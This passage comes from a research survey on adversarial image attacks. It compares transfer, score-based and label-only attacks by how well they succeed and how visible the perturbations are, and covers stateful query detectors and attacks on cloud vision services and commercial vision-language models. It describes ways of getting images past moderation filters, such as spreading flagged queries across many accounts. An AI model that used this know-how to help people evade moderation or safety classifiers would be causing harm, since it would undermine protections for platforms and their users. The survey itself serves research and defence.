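A generative attack trains a second network, the *generator*, to produce perturbations. During training, the classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to make it fail on a large set of images. The attacker can then perturb a new image in one pass:

x′ = Clip(G(x), ε)

G(x) is the generator's output, and the clipping step brings it within the budget.

Because the generator is trained to fool the classifier on thousands of photographs with a single set of parameters, it tends to learn patterns that are effective across images. Such patterns often work across models too, and the best generators are among the strongest transfer attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, CDA fooled Inception-v3 97.8% of the time and the vision transformer 82.1% of the time.

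The same training tends to make the perturbation conspicuous. The generator's raw output has no size limit, so clipping sets every value over the budget to the limit and can saturate large areas. The patterns are coarse and vary little from one photograph to the next, so they are poorly matched to texture that might hide them. Target models classified almost every CDA example as "harp". Participants in Zhao and colleagues' user study rated generator images the lowest in visual quality.

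### Do shared perturbations affect people?

If people also use the patterns that fool many models, a perturbation made to transfer widely should influence human judgements. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the eye's loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is twice the usual budget for transfer attacks and large enough to notice on a screen.

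Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors when the perturbation favoured the wrong label. The researchers also flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the image. The flipped perturbations caused fewer errors, so the errors didn't come only from degrading the picture. In another condition, the image belonged to neither class, and participants chose the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance.

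The short viewing time leaves open whether the perturbation affects normal vision or only a hurried first guess. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. The researchers showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither did. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. The researchers attribute the effect more to statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks than to the details of any one network.

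Both experiments suggest that perturbations made on several models contain some structure that people respond to. However, the effects were small and appeared in forced choices between two options, so a few more "cat" answers don't mean that the image looked like a cat. The experiments also mainly compared perturbed images with controls, so they don't establish that people respond more strongly to perturbations that transfer better.

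People may be influenced by a perturbation they don't notice. The bias in the 2023 experiment was present at 2/255, a level at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants mostly failed to notice that a photograph had been altered. A pattern that both people and models respond to could therefore be hard to see at low enough contrast. At 16/255, the contrast is high enough for the pattern's saturation and coarseness to make it visible.

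## How queries to the target shrink the perturbation

A transfer attack needs a large perturbation because the surrogate's gradient poorly approximates the target's. An attacker who can query the target gets better information, since every output depends on the target's own decision boundary. The attack is still black-box, but with enough queries the perturbation can become almost as small as a white-box one. In Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues' face-recognition survey, for example, viewers could hardly detect the Bandits attack, which had only query access.

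### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker could estimate each gradient by slightly raising and lowering every pixel value in turn and comparing the scores the target returns, but this would take about 300,000 queries for a photograph with 150,528 values.

The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), known as NES, changes every value at once. The attacker draws a list u of random numbers, one per pixel value, and submits two images, one with a small multiple of u added and one with it subtracted. If S is the score the attacker wants to raise, the difference shows how steeply it rises along u:

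[S(x + σu) − S(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ u · ∇S

The attacker multiplies u by this slope and averages the result over many random directions to estimate the whole gradient. The attacker then takes PGD steps using the estimate in place of the true gradient.

If the scores are exact and the model is locally linear, a gradient estimated from q random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(q/(q + d)) with the true gradient. For the photograph, 100 directions (200 queries) give a cosine of about 0.026, which is in the range of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between different networks. So 200 queries give roughly as good a direction as a typical surrogate does without querying the target.

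Repeating queries helps because the errors in query estimates are random and mostly cancel, whereas a surrogate's gradient differs from the target's in much the same way at every step, so its errors add up. Ten steps with 400 directions each would together reach a cosine of about 0.16 with the target's gradient if that gradient stayed the same. The attacker would also know from the scores whether each step had helped.

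Later attacks save queries in other ways. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based methods, including the four from the face-recognition survey. Bandits reuses its gradient estimate from one step to the next. SimBA tries one direction at a time and keeps any change that raises the score. Square picks a random square of the image, moves each colour channel there up or down by the full budget, and keeps the change if the score rises. This makes its perturbations saturated and blocky, which helps explain why people spotted them far more often than those of the other three attacks in the survey.

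Researchers disagree about how hard score-based attacks are to stop. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes them as generally stronger than label-only attacks and harder to defend against. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), Lee, Fang and Chang write that an operator can easily defend against them by truncating the scores or adding noise. An operator can also return only the label.

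### Working from the label alone

A small change to a correctly classified image usually leaves the label as it was, so a label-only attacker who starts from the original learns almost nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order with their Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

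1. Start from random noise that the target labels differently from the original. For a targeted attack, start from a photograph of the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and check again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
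5. Repeat until the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

The attack also adjusts its step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the length of a step, so the attack takes shorter steps.

The Boundary Attack gets little information from a rejected step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), published two years later, introduced a method that uses the rejections too. It first runs a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the boundary. It then submits many copies of that point, each with a small random change. The label returned for each copy shows which side of the boundary the change leads to. The attack adds the changes that lead to one side, subtracts those that lead to the other, and takes the average to estimate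 the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It steps in that direction, further into the region with the wrong label, and then searches back towards the original for a closer boundary point.

An attacker loses little by seeing only labels, which show only which side of the boundary an image is on. At a flat boundary, the first round of 100 labels gives an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.02, roughly what NES would get from 100 scores. A label-only attack is handicapped more by having to start far from the original image, where the perturbation is obvious.

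### Perturbation size against number of queries

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 using 100 photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, with the equivalent root-mean-square change per value in brackets.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.9 (24/255) | 32.0 (21/255) | 2.7 (1.8/255) |
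| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.8 (6.4/255) | 2.3 (1.5/255) | 0.84 (0.55/255) |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.5 (58/255) | 82.9 (54/255) | 40.9 (27/255) |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 72.0 (47/255) | 38.8 (25/255) | 11.0 (7.2/255) |

After 1,000 queries, every attack in the table leaves a change that an attentive viewer would probably notice. After 20,000, the perturbations from both untargeted attacks are well below the 4/255 to 8/255 range where people start to notice, but those from the targeted attacks are not. Targeted attacks start from a photograph of something else, so the remaining perturbation can look like a faint second picture.

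A version of HopSkipJump that minimizes the L∞ distance is easier to compare with transfer attacks, which usually limit the perturbation to 16/255. Its median perturbation was about 14.5/255 after 1,000 queries, 4.3/255 after 5,000 and 1.8/255 after 20,000. It therefore took about 1,000 queries to get half the images under the usual transfer limit.

Chen and colleagues write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare it with a targeted white-box attack, which reached an average distance of 0.96. Targeted HopSkipJump was still at 11.0 after 20,000 queries, more than ten times as far. The untargeted result of 0.84 is about nine times the best white-box median given earlier for a ResNet-50 (0.09). Perturbations of either size are unlikely to be visible, but the query attack had not yet found the nearest point on the boundary.

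With enough queries, an attack without access to the model's gradients can make perturbations nearly as small as attacks that use them. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50 until it stopped improving, which took an average of 1.2 million queries per image. The typical change was then about 0.08/255 per value, compared with 0.07/255 for DeepFool and 0.12/255 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both use gradients. DeepFool needed only about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. For an attacker who can make over a million queries per image, access to the parameters therefore mainly reduces the number of queries needed.

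Smaller images need fewer queries, as the cosine formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, untargeted HopSkipJump reduced the perturbation to below 3/255 per value after 1,000 queries, and the targeted version came close to white-box distances after 5,000 to 10,000.

Later research has concentrated on using fewer queries. RayS, an L∞ attack, considers only perturbations that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and flips the signs in rectangular blocks to find a direction in which the decision boundary is closer. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), RayS reached a median perturbation of 8/255 in 328 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. But RayS fails to find very small perturbations.

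*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from surrogates to this kind of directional search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches a latent space, a compressed representation of images, instead of the pixels, aiming to keep the result visually convincing with few queries.

### What queries cost in practice

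Rate limits do little to prevent large numbers of queries. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 20,000 queries in 11 minutes or 1.2 million in 11 hours. Fees are a bigger obstacle. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the few earlier label-only attacks on commercial services covered only three to five images because of the cost.

Real services also accept only whole pixel levels, whereas laboratory attacks rely on much finer adjustments. This restriction probably helped make a commercial detector of sexual images much harder to fool than laboratory models when Debenedetti and colleagues attacked it with RayS. The attack reduced the median perturbation only to 32/255, which they describe as noticeable. Brendel and colleagues also found two commercial models from Clarifai harder to attack than ImageNet networks, and some of their adversarial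 examples had slightly noticeable noise.

A moderation system adds another difficulty for the attacker, because it reacts to the banned images it detects. Getting such an image past the filter takes many attempts with different versions, and the filter flags every version it recognizes. Debenedetti and colleagues counted these flagged queries for standard attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each photograph's original label as banned. The table gives the median number of flagged queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 (about 6.6/255 per value) or an L∞ distance of 8/255.

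| Attack | Distance reached | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries were flagged in every case, because random changes around a point on a flat boundary land on the banned side about half the time. Score-based attacks draw more flags because they start from the banned image, so almost every query before the first success is flagged.

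Under the rules Meta published in 2023, an account could not post for a day after seven violations. At seven flagged queries per account, the 953 that HopSkipJump makes for one image would use up about 136 accounts, and the perturbation would still be large enough for an attentive viewer to notice. Debenedetti and colleagues designed variants that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. Their version of RayS cut flagged queries by more than half and made two to three times as many queries overall. Their version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones.

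Operators can also detect an attack from its queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed recording past queries and searching them for suspicious sequences. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, explain that such sequences are hard to avoid because the final image has to be close to the original. An attacker who refines it step by step therefore submits many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight reduces each image to a set of short codes and compares them with the codes of earlier queries from all accounts. It detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it detected, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

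But some harmless images are also nearly identical, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that detectors of this kind have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Lee and colleagues measured the problem by hiding attack queries among ordinary photographs and camera stills. On ImageNet, Blacklight's default settings gave an average detection rate of 91% and a false positive rate of 42%.

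Lee and colleagues added a second check. After their system finds a group of similar images, it tests whether the model's score for the original label drifts over the sequence. In an attack, each query depends on the previous answers, so the scores are correlated over time, while those for camera stills should not be. This check raised the average detection rate to 100% and cut false positives to 6%. The system usually detected an attack within 45 queries, while HopSkipJump would still be collecting the 100 labels for its first gradient estimate. Attackers have found ways around Blacklight, so a detector that works on known attacks may fail on later ones. But when Lee and colleagues tested an attack that adds noise to its queries to make them look less repetitive, the noise needed to escape detection was so large that the attack failed.

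### When the queries run out

The result of stopping an attack early depends on where the attack started. A score-based attack starts from the original image, so if it stops early, the image may look unchanged but still be classified correctly. A label-only attack starts from an image the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, so the image fools the target at every stage but may be visibly altered if the attack stops early. After 45 queries, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack has produced little more than the noise it started with.

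Chen and colleagues describe a variant of the Boundary Attack that uses a surrogate's gradient to choose its random steps. It needs far fewer queries, provided that the surrogate's gradient gives some indication of the target's. Even four queries would help a transfer attacker whose example works at 16/255, because a binary search over the 16 whole-level budgets could find a smaller one that still works, as long as the label changes only once as the budget increases.

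An attacker who cannot query the target can only use transfer attacks. Query monitoring cannot detect these, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* recommends combining it with defences against transfer. But the attacker cannot tell which images need a perturbation of only 2/255 and which need 16/255, so has to use 16/255 on all of them.

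## What studies of visibility and transfer have measured

Most researchers compare transfer attacks at the same perturbation budget, usually 16/255. At that budget, the attacks that transfer best tend to be the easiest to see. A 2026 study instead compared attacks at equal success rates and found that the stronger ones were usually fainter. Both findings can hold because a stronger attack needs a smaller budget to reach a given success rate.

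### Visibility at a budget of 16/255

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test at a single budget. They applied 23 transfer attacks and a plain PGD baseline to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They scored the altered images on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and ΔE, a measure of colour difference.

PGD had the best score on every metric except SSIM, where only the two versions of RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate, did better. The table gives the results for PGD and seven of the other attacks. A lower LPIPS or a higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original.

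| Attack | Type | LPIPS | PSNR | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 0.175 | 28.1 | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | Resizes and pads the image | 0.176 | 28.0 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| FIA | Disrupts important features | 0.225 | 26.5 | 97.5% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| RFA | Robust surrogate | 0.226 | 24.5 | 77.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
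| GAPF | Generator | 0.250 | 25.4 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% |
| MI | Momentum | 0.290 | 24.9 | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| CDA | Generator | 0.337 | 24.2 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |
| BIA | Generator | 0.400 | 24.6 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 50.3% |

(The vision transformer already misclassified 5.3% of the unaltered photographs, so its success rates include some errors that the attacks did not cause.)

The generators were among the strongest and most visible attacks. CDA had the worst PSNR and ΔE of all the attacks, and BIA had the worst SSIM and LPIPS. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility for transfer.

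The sacrifice in imperceptibility can be very small, though. DI was almost exactly as faint as PGD and fooled DenseNet-121 on nearly every image. Two other attacks also came within 0.003 of PGD's LPIPS and fooled all four ordinary target models more often than PGD did. One, DSM, retrains the surrogate. The other, TI, shifts the image. It used shifts of at most 2 pixels in this test, compared with up to 7 in the version Dong and colleagues designed, so its perturbations may have been less coarse than theirs.

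More visible attacks did not always transfer better. BIA's LPIPS was nearly twice FIA's, yet the two attacks did about equally well on the convolutional networks, and FIA did better on the transformer. MI was much more visible than DI but transferred less well to every target in the table. Visibility and transfer rise together over the whole set of attacks, but the less visible of two particular methods at 16/255 could easily transfer better.

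Which attack scores as least visible sometimes depends on the metric. RFA, whose perturbations are smooth, had the best SSIM of any attack but the second-worst PSNR.

To check the metrics against human judgement, Zhao and colleagues gave ten graduate students 3,000 pairs of altered images made from ten photographs. Most pairs showed one photograph altered by two different attacks, but a few showed the same attack twice as a check. The students chose the image with higher visual quality or said the two were similar. The generators also ranked last by the students' choices.

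This user study ranks the attacks but gives little evidence of whether anyone would notice a given perturbation. The students never had to decide whether an image had been altered and did not compare it with the original. They also already knew about adversarial examples, so they may have recognised kinds of noise that other people would attribute to a bad camera.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to identify which attack had altered an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it identified the generators' images perfectly. The network was given no unaltered images, so it is unclear how well it would distinguish attacked images from ordinary photographs.

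### Visibility at equal success rates

PGD's faint perturbations are of little use to an attacker if they rarely work. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that the apparent conflict between transfer and imperceptibility is an artefact of comparing attacks at one budget. They favour a *matched-success comparison*, which gives each attack the budget it needs to reach the same success rate and then compares how visible the perturbations are.

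They tested attacks on 1,000 images, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives some of their results at 16/255. MEF is the attack that looks for a flat region of high loss, and MDCSMEF is a version of it whose step sizes shrink separately for each pixel value.

| Attack | Reported success | Estimated success on unseen models | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 22% | 0.155 | 28.6 |
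| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 35% | 0.289 | 26.9 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 51% | 0.296 | 26.9 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 71% | 0.262 | 26.6 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 78% | 0.214 | 28.1 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 96% | 0.293 | 26.2 |

The reported rates are averages over eight models, including the surrogate. An attack that always fooled the surrogate and never fooled another model would still score 12.5%. The third column excludes the surrogate on the assumption that every attack always fools it, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found for several of these attacks. For PGD, the calculation is (8 × 31.98 − 100) / 7, or about 22%. OPS is therefore about four times as successful as PGD on unseen models, compared with three times in the reported averages.

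Even at this one budget, the strongest attacks are not always the most visible. MDCSMEF was nearly twice as successful as MI-FGSM and scored better on six of the study's nine metrics, including PSNR and LPIPS.

The attack that resizes and pads the image has an LPIPS score of 0.176 in Zhao and colleagues' study and 0.296 in Dai and colleagues' study. The most likely explanation for the difference is momentum. Zhao and colleagues tested each technique alone, whereas the standard benchmark code usually combines image transformations with momentum, and 0.296 is close to the score for MI-FGSM, which uses momentum. If so, momentum causes most of the extra visibility and resizing the image adds very little.

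To compare attacks at equal success rates, Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255. Stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate at budgets much smaller than PGD's 16/255, and had better visibility scores at those budgets. In the clearest published example, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 to reach a success rate of about 50%, while MDCSMEF needed 6/255.

That is a large difference in visibility. The PSNR scores at 16/255 imply that MI-FGSM changes each pixel value by about 11.5 levels (root-mean-square) and MDCSMEF by about 10. If those changes scale with the budget, they would be about 16 levels for MI-FGSM at 22/255 and 4 for MDCSMEF at 6/255. Attentive viewers start to notice perturbations at budgets between 4/255 and 8/255, a range that includes MDCSMEF's budget and is well below MI-FGSM's.

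This comparison holds even though the average includes the surrogate. If both attacks always fool the surrogate, a reported rate of 50% means a rate of about 43% on the unseen models for either attack. If a stronger attack sometimes failed on the surrogate at a small budget, it would have to do slightly better on the unseen models to reach the same average, which would strengthen Dai and colleagues' case.

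### Checking the claim on other results

Zhao and colleagues also ran their attacks at 8/255, which allows a partial check with different code and more images. The next table compares PGD at 16/255 with several attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.175 | 34 |
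| DI | 8/255 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 0.062 | 36 |
| FIA | 8/255 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 26.2% | 0.086 | 86 |
| RFA, slightly robust surrogate | 8/255 | 92.9% | 86.8% | 73.1% | 41.6% | 0.086 | 41 |
| BIA | 8/255 | 72.3% | 82.3% | 41.6% | 18.7% | 0.161 | 123 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 53.9% | 50.7% | 28.0% | 12.7% | 0.058 | 15 |
| GAP | 8/255 | 39.4% | 50.8% | 32.0% | 14.7% | 0.125 | 57 |

DI at 8/255 beat PGD at 16/255 on three of the four targets and was within a point of it on the fourth, with about a third of the LPIPS. FIA and the slightly robust surrogate beat PGD at 16/255 on all four targets with about half the LPIPS, as did three other attacks in the same study. The main claim therefore holds well beyond Dai and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who only needs PGD's success rate can usually get it with a fainter perturbation by using a better attack.

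There are exceptions. BIA at 8/255 had almost the same average success as PGD at 16/255 (about 54%), but its LPIPS was only slightly lower. GAP, another generator, is a clearer exception. At 16/255 it transferred better than PGD to all four targets, but at 8/255 its average success was slightly below PGD's and it was worse on all five visibility metrics. An attack's advantage at one budget can disappear at another, so a ranking made at 16/255 doesn't reliably predict which attack will be least visible at equal success.

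The generators may have done badly at 8/255 partly because Zhao and colleagues trained them with a limit of 10/255 and then clipped their output to the budget under test. Clipping to 8/255 removes part of a pattern that the generator had learned to use as a whole.

FID is also an exception to the general result. FIA, the slightly robust surrogate and DI all had a worse FID at 8/255 than PGD had at 16/255, even though their other scores were better. An attack that disturbs the features of many networks may raise FID without a matching change in what people see. The same could happen to LPIPS, but PSNR and SSIM, which don't use a network, were consistent with LPIPS here.

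### More success from the same attack

The matched-success comparison shows that a better attack can be fainter at equal success, but not that a given attack can succeed more often without becoming more visible. MDCSMEF succeeded about 50% of the time at 6/255 and 81% at 16/255. MI-FGSM needed an increase from 16/255 to 22/255 to raise its success rate from 43% to 50%.

Zhao and colleagues tested each method at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. At the larger budget, every method fooled all four targets more often and scored worse on all five visibility metrics. For PGD, doubling the budget raised success on DenseNet-121 from 54% to 80% and tripled LPIPS.

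Dai and colleagues' own method assumes that success and low visibility still conflict to some degree. They look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results where neither success nor visibility can improve without the other getting worse. If attackers could always raise success without making the perturbation more visible, the frontier would be a single point. A new attack can move the whole frontier, as Dai and colleagues show, but an attacker already on it can gain success only by accepting a more visible perturbation.

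The choice of perturbation budget matters most when the target is hard to fool. The best of Zhao and colleagues' attacks fooled the vision transformer on 42% of images at 8/255, while CDA fooled it on 82% at 16/255. Newer attacks such as OPS would probably do better at both budgets, but Dai and colleagues report an average over all eight models, which can hide a large gap between easy and hard targets.

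Transfer attacks also still need larger perturbations than white-box attacks. MDCSMEF fooled about 43% of unseen models with perturbations of up to 6/255. With white-box access, Carlini and Wagner needed only about 1.5/255 on average, even to force a randomly chosen wrong label.

Dai and colleagues used no human judges, which they list as a limitation. People would very likely see the difference between perturbations of 6/255 and 22/255. Smaller differences in budget are a less reliable guide to visibility, because a strong attack may produce a coarser pattern that people notice at a lower budget. A user study like Zhao and colleagues', but with each attack set to the same success rate, would test this directly.

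### Cloud vision services

Laboratory tests like these may make transfer look easier than it is in practice. Zhao and colleagues' surrogate and ordinary targets were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs and use the same 1,000 labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most transfer studies share this design. They argue that it overstates transfer because a real attacker seldom knows the target's training data or labels.

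To avoid overlap with the target models' training data, Jalwana and colleagues collected about 2 million images online and trained their surrogates on some of them. Perturbations made against single-class surrogates lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models by an average of 11 to 21 percentage points. These surrogates were also much simpler than a 1,000-class network, so the difference in training data only partly explains the modest effect.

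Commercial services are a stricter test because their training data, architecture and labels are unknown. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested adversarial images on the vision services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). Its object-recognition test used 36,000 adversarial examples, made from 200 photographs with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. The attacks were older ones, such as FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

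These services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's. The researchers therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept as correct for each class. They counted an attack as successful if none of those labels appeared above a set confidence level.

The next table gives the average success rates for the main set of attacks, which used ResNet surrogates, and for a random noise test. In the noise test, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 25.5 levels, trying new patterns until one fooled their surrogate or they reached 1,000 attempts.

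| Service | Average success of the attacks | Success of selected random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the services, because they tested only ten kinds of object and matched the services' labels to those objects by hand. But within each service, random noise did better than the average computed attack, even though it used no gradients.

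The noise's one advantage was that it had the largest L2 norm possible under its L∞ limit, because every value changed by the maximum amount. Across the computed attacks, too, success correlated strongly with the L2 norm, at above 0.8. Its correlation with the L∞ norm was at most 0.41, and the researchers attribute most of that to the two norms tending to rise together.

Since PSNR depends on the L2 norm, this result is also about visibility. The attacks that worked best on the cloud services were mostly those with the lowest PSNR. The random noise had a PSNR of about 20 decibels, which anyone would see as heavy grain. Minimum-distance attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's did worst, with success rates about 12 percentage points below FGSM's.

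The correlation doesn't prove that a larger L2 norm causes better transfer, because the attacks also differ in how they choose a direction. The noise test comes closer to showing this, but it didn't compare the noise with weaker noise under the same L∞ limit. Some of its success may reflect how poorly these services classify grainy photographs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, random noise of about the same strength made ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify 14% to 33% of images.

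Zhao and colleagues later tested newer attacks on Google's service at 16/255, with 100 images for each attack. PGD succeeded on 55%, DI on 65%, FIA on 74%, CDA on 86% and GAPF on 94%. These rates are not comparable with the 23.2% above because Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the service's top label as a success, even if the new label might also fit the picture. With 100 images, the difference between PGD and DI could easily be chance. The lead of the two generators, CDA and GAPF, is too large to be chance, and people rated the generators' images worst for visual quality.

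### Commercial vision-language models

Recent tests mostly attack vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. These attacks are usually targeted, because the attacker wants the model to describe the image as if it were a different one. In the early ImageNet tests, targeted attacks on image classifiers rarely transferred, even with average changes of more than 20 levels.

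*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its default budget is 16/255, the same as in most ImageNet studies. This is strong evidence that targeted attacks can now transfer to commercial models, but results at a single budget don't show how much of that success would remain with a fainter perturbation.

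An earlier paper, *Chain of Attack* (2024), did vary the budget. Larger budgets made its attack more effective but lowered image quality, so the paper recommends about 8/255 as a compromise.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On LLaVA, an open vision-language model, every attack tested succeeded more often as the budget rose. At 16/255 the new attack reached 66%, while the others levelled off at around 40% to 50%. It gained 16 points or more over them without a larger budget, the kind of improvement Dai and colleagues describe. But on GPT-4o and Gemini, the same attack reached at most 20% at 16/255.

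This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rate of over 90% that the 2025 paper reports for GPT-4o, because success means something different for each attack. The 2025 attack pushes the model towards one chosen image, while the 2026 attack is designed to disrupt the link between picture and language in general, so that it works across different tasks. The two rates therefore can't be used to rank the attacks.

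*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) provides the most informative sweep of perturbation budgets for commercial models. It reports the average success rate of one targeted attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 pairs of images. The table compares those rates with what viewers noticed at the same budgets in the two human studies described earlier. The comparison is approximate because those studies used different attacks and images.

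| Budget | Success on the three models | Single images (Redgrave and Czajka) | Side-by-side pairs (pose-estimation study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | A majority noticed | Average rating below "perceptible but not annoying" |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | More than 80% noticed | Average rating below "perceptible but not annoying" |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | Not tested | Average rating closer to "annoying" |
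| 32/255 | 80.0% | Not tested | Average rating closer to "annoying" |

The attack almost never worked at the budget where viewers just began to notice perturbations. It worked on most images only at 16/255 and above, and the paper describes 32/255 as far above the usual limit for an imperceptible change. The success rate at 16/255 is fairly reliable because it was within 3 points of the result of a larger test with 1,000 pairs. The success rate at 4/255 amounts to about four images in a hundred for each model.

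Increasing the perturbation budget helped much more than extra computation. Running the attack for two-thirds longer at 16/255 raised the average success rate by 2.3 points, while doubling the budget raised it by 20 points.

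## Methods designed to transfer without being noticed

For any one transfer attack, a higher success rate usually means a more visible perturbation. Researchers have tried to raise the success rate without making the perturbation more visible. Some choose a separate perturbation budget for each image or spread the change differently over the pixels, while others alter colour and texture instead of adding noise.

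### A budget for each image

A transfer attacker usually applies the full budget to every image, without knowing how much each one needs. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, estimate this with models of their own. They compute the perturbation on one group, the training models, and use a second group, the validation models, only to check it:

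1. Compute a perturbation on the training models with a budget of 4/255.
2. Look up the probability that the validation models give to the correct label.
3. If it is below a set threshold, stop and keep the perturbation.
4. Otherwise, raise the budget by 4/255 and continue from the current perturbation, up to a maximum of 20/255.

The method borrows from model selection in machine learning, where researchers compare trained classifiers on held-out data because accuracy on the training data favours classifiers that have memorised it. Here the perturbation corresponds to the classifier, and the training models correspond to the training data. A perturbation that fools only the training models may have overfitted to them, but one that also fools a held-out model is more likely to fool the target. Carlini and Wagner's κ also adds a safety margin, but one measured on the surrogate itself.

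If the two groups are too alike, the attack fools the validation models too easily and stops too early. Liu, Zhang and Zhang therefore look for a division in which attacks transfer poorly both between the groups and between the models within each group. They can do this without querying the target.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target. The reward for each successful example was 1 divided by its budget in pixel levels. At an average reward of 0.115, which corresponds to a fixed budget of about 8.7/255, the adaptive attack succeeded up to 16.1 percentage points more often than the same attack with a fixed budget.

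However, attacks with the same average reward can differ in visibility. If half the successful examples used 4/255 and half used 20/255, the average reward would be 0.15, the same as for a fixed budget of 6.7/255. But the average budget would be 12/255, and half the images would probably look noisy. Liu, Zhang and Zhang also chose the stopping threshold by testing examples on the target, which a pure transfer attacker couldn't do.

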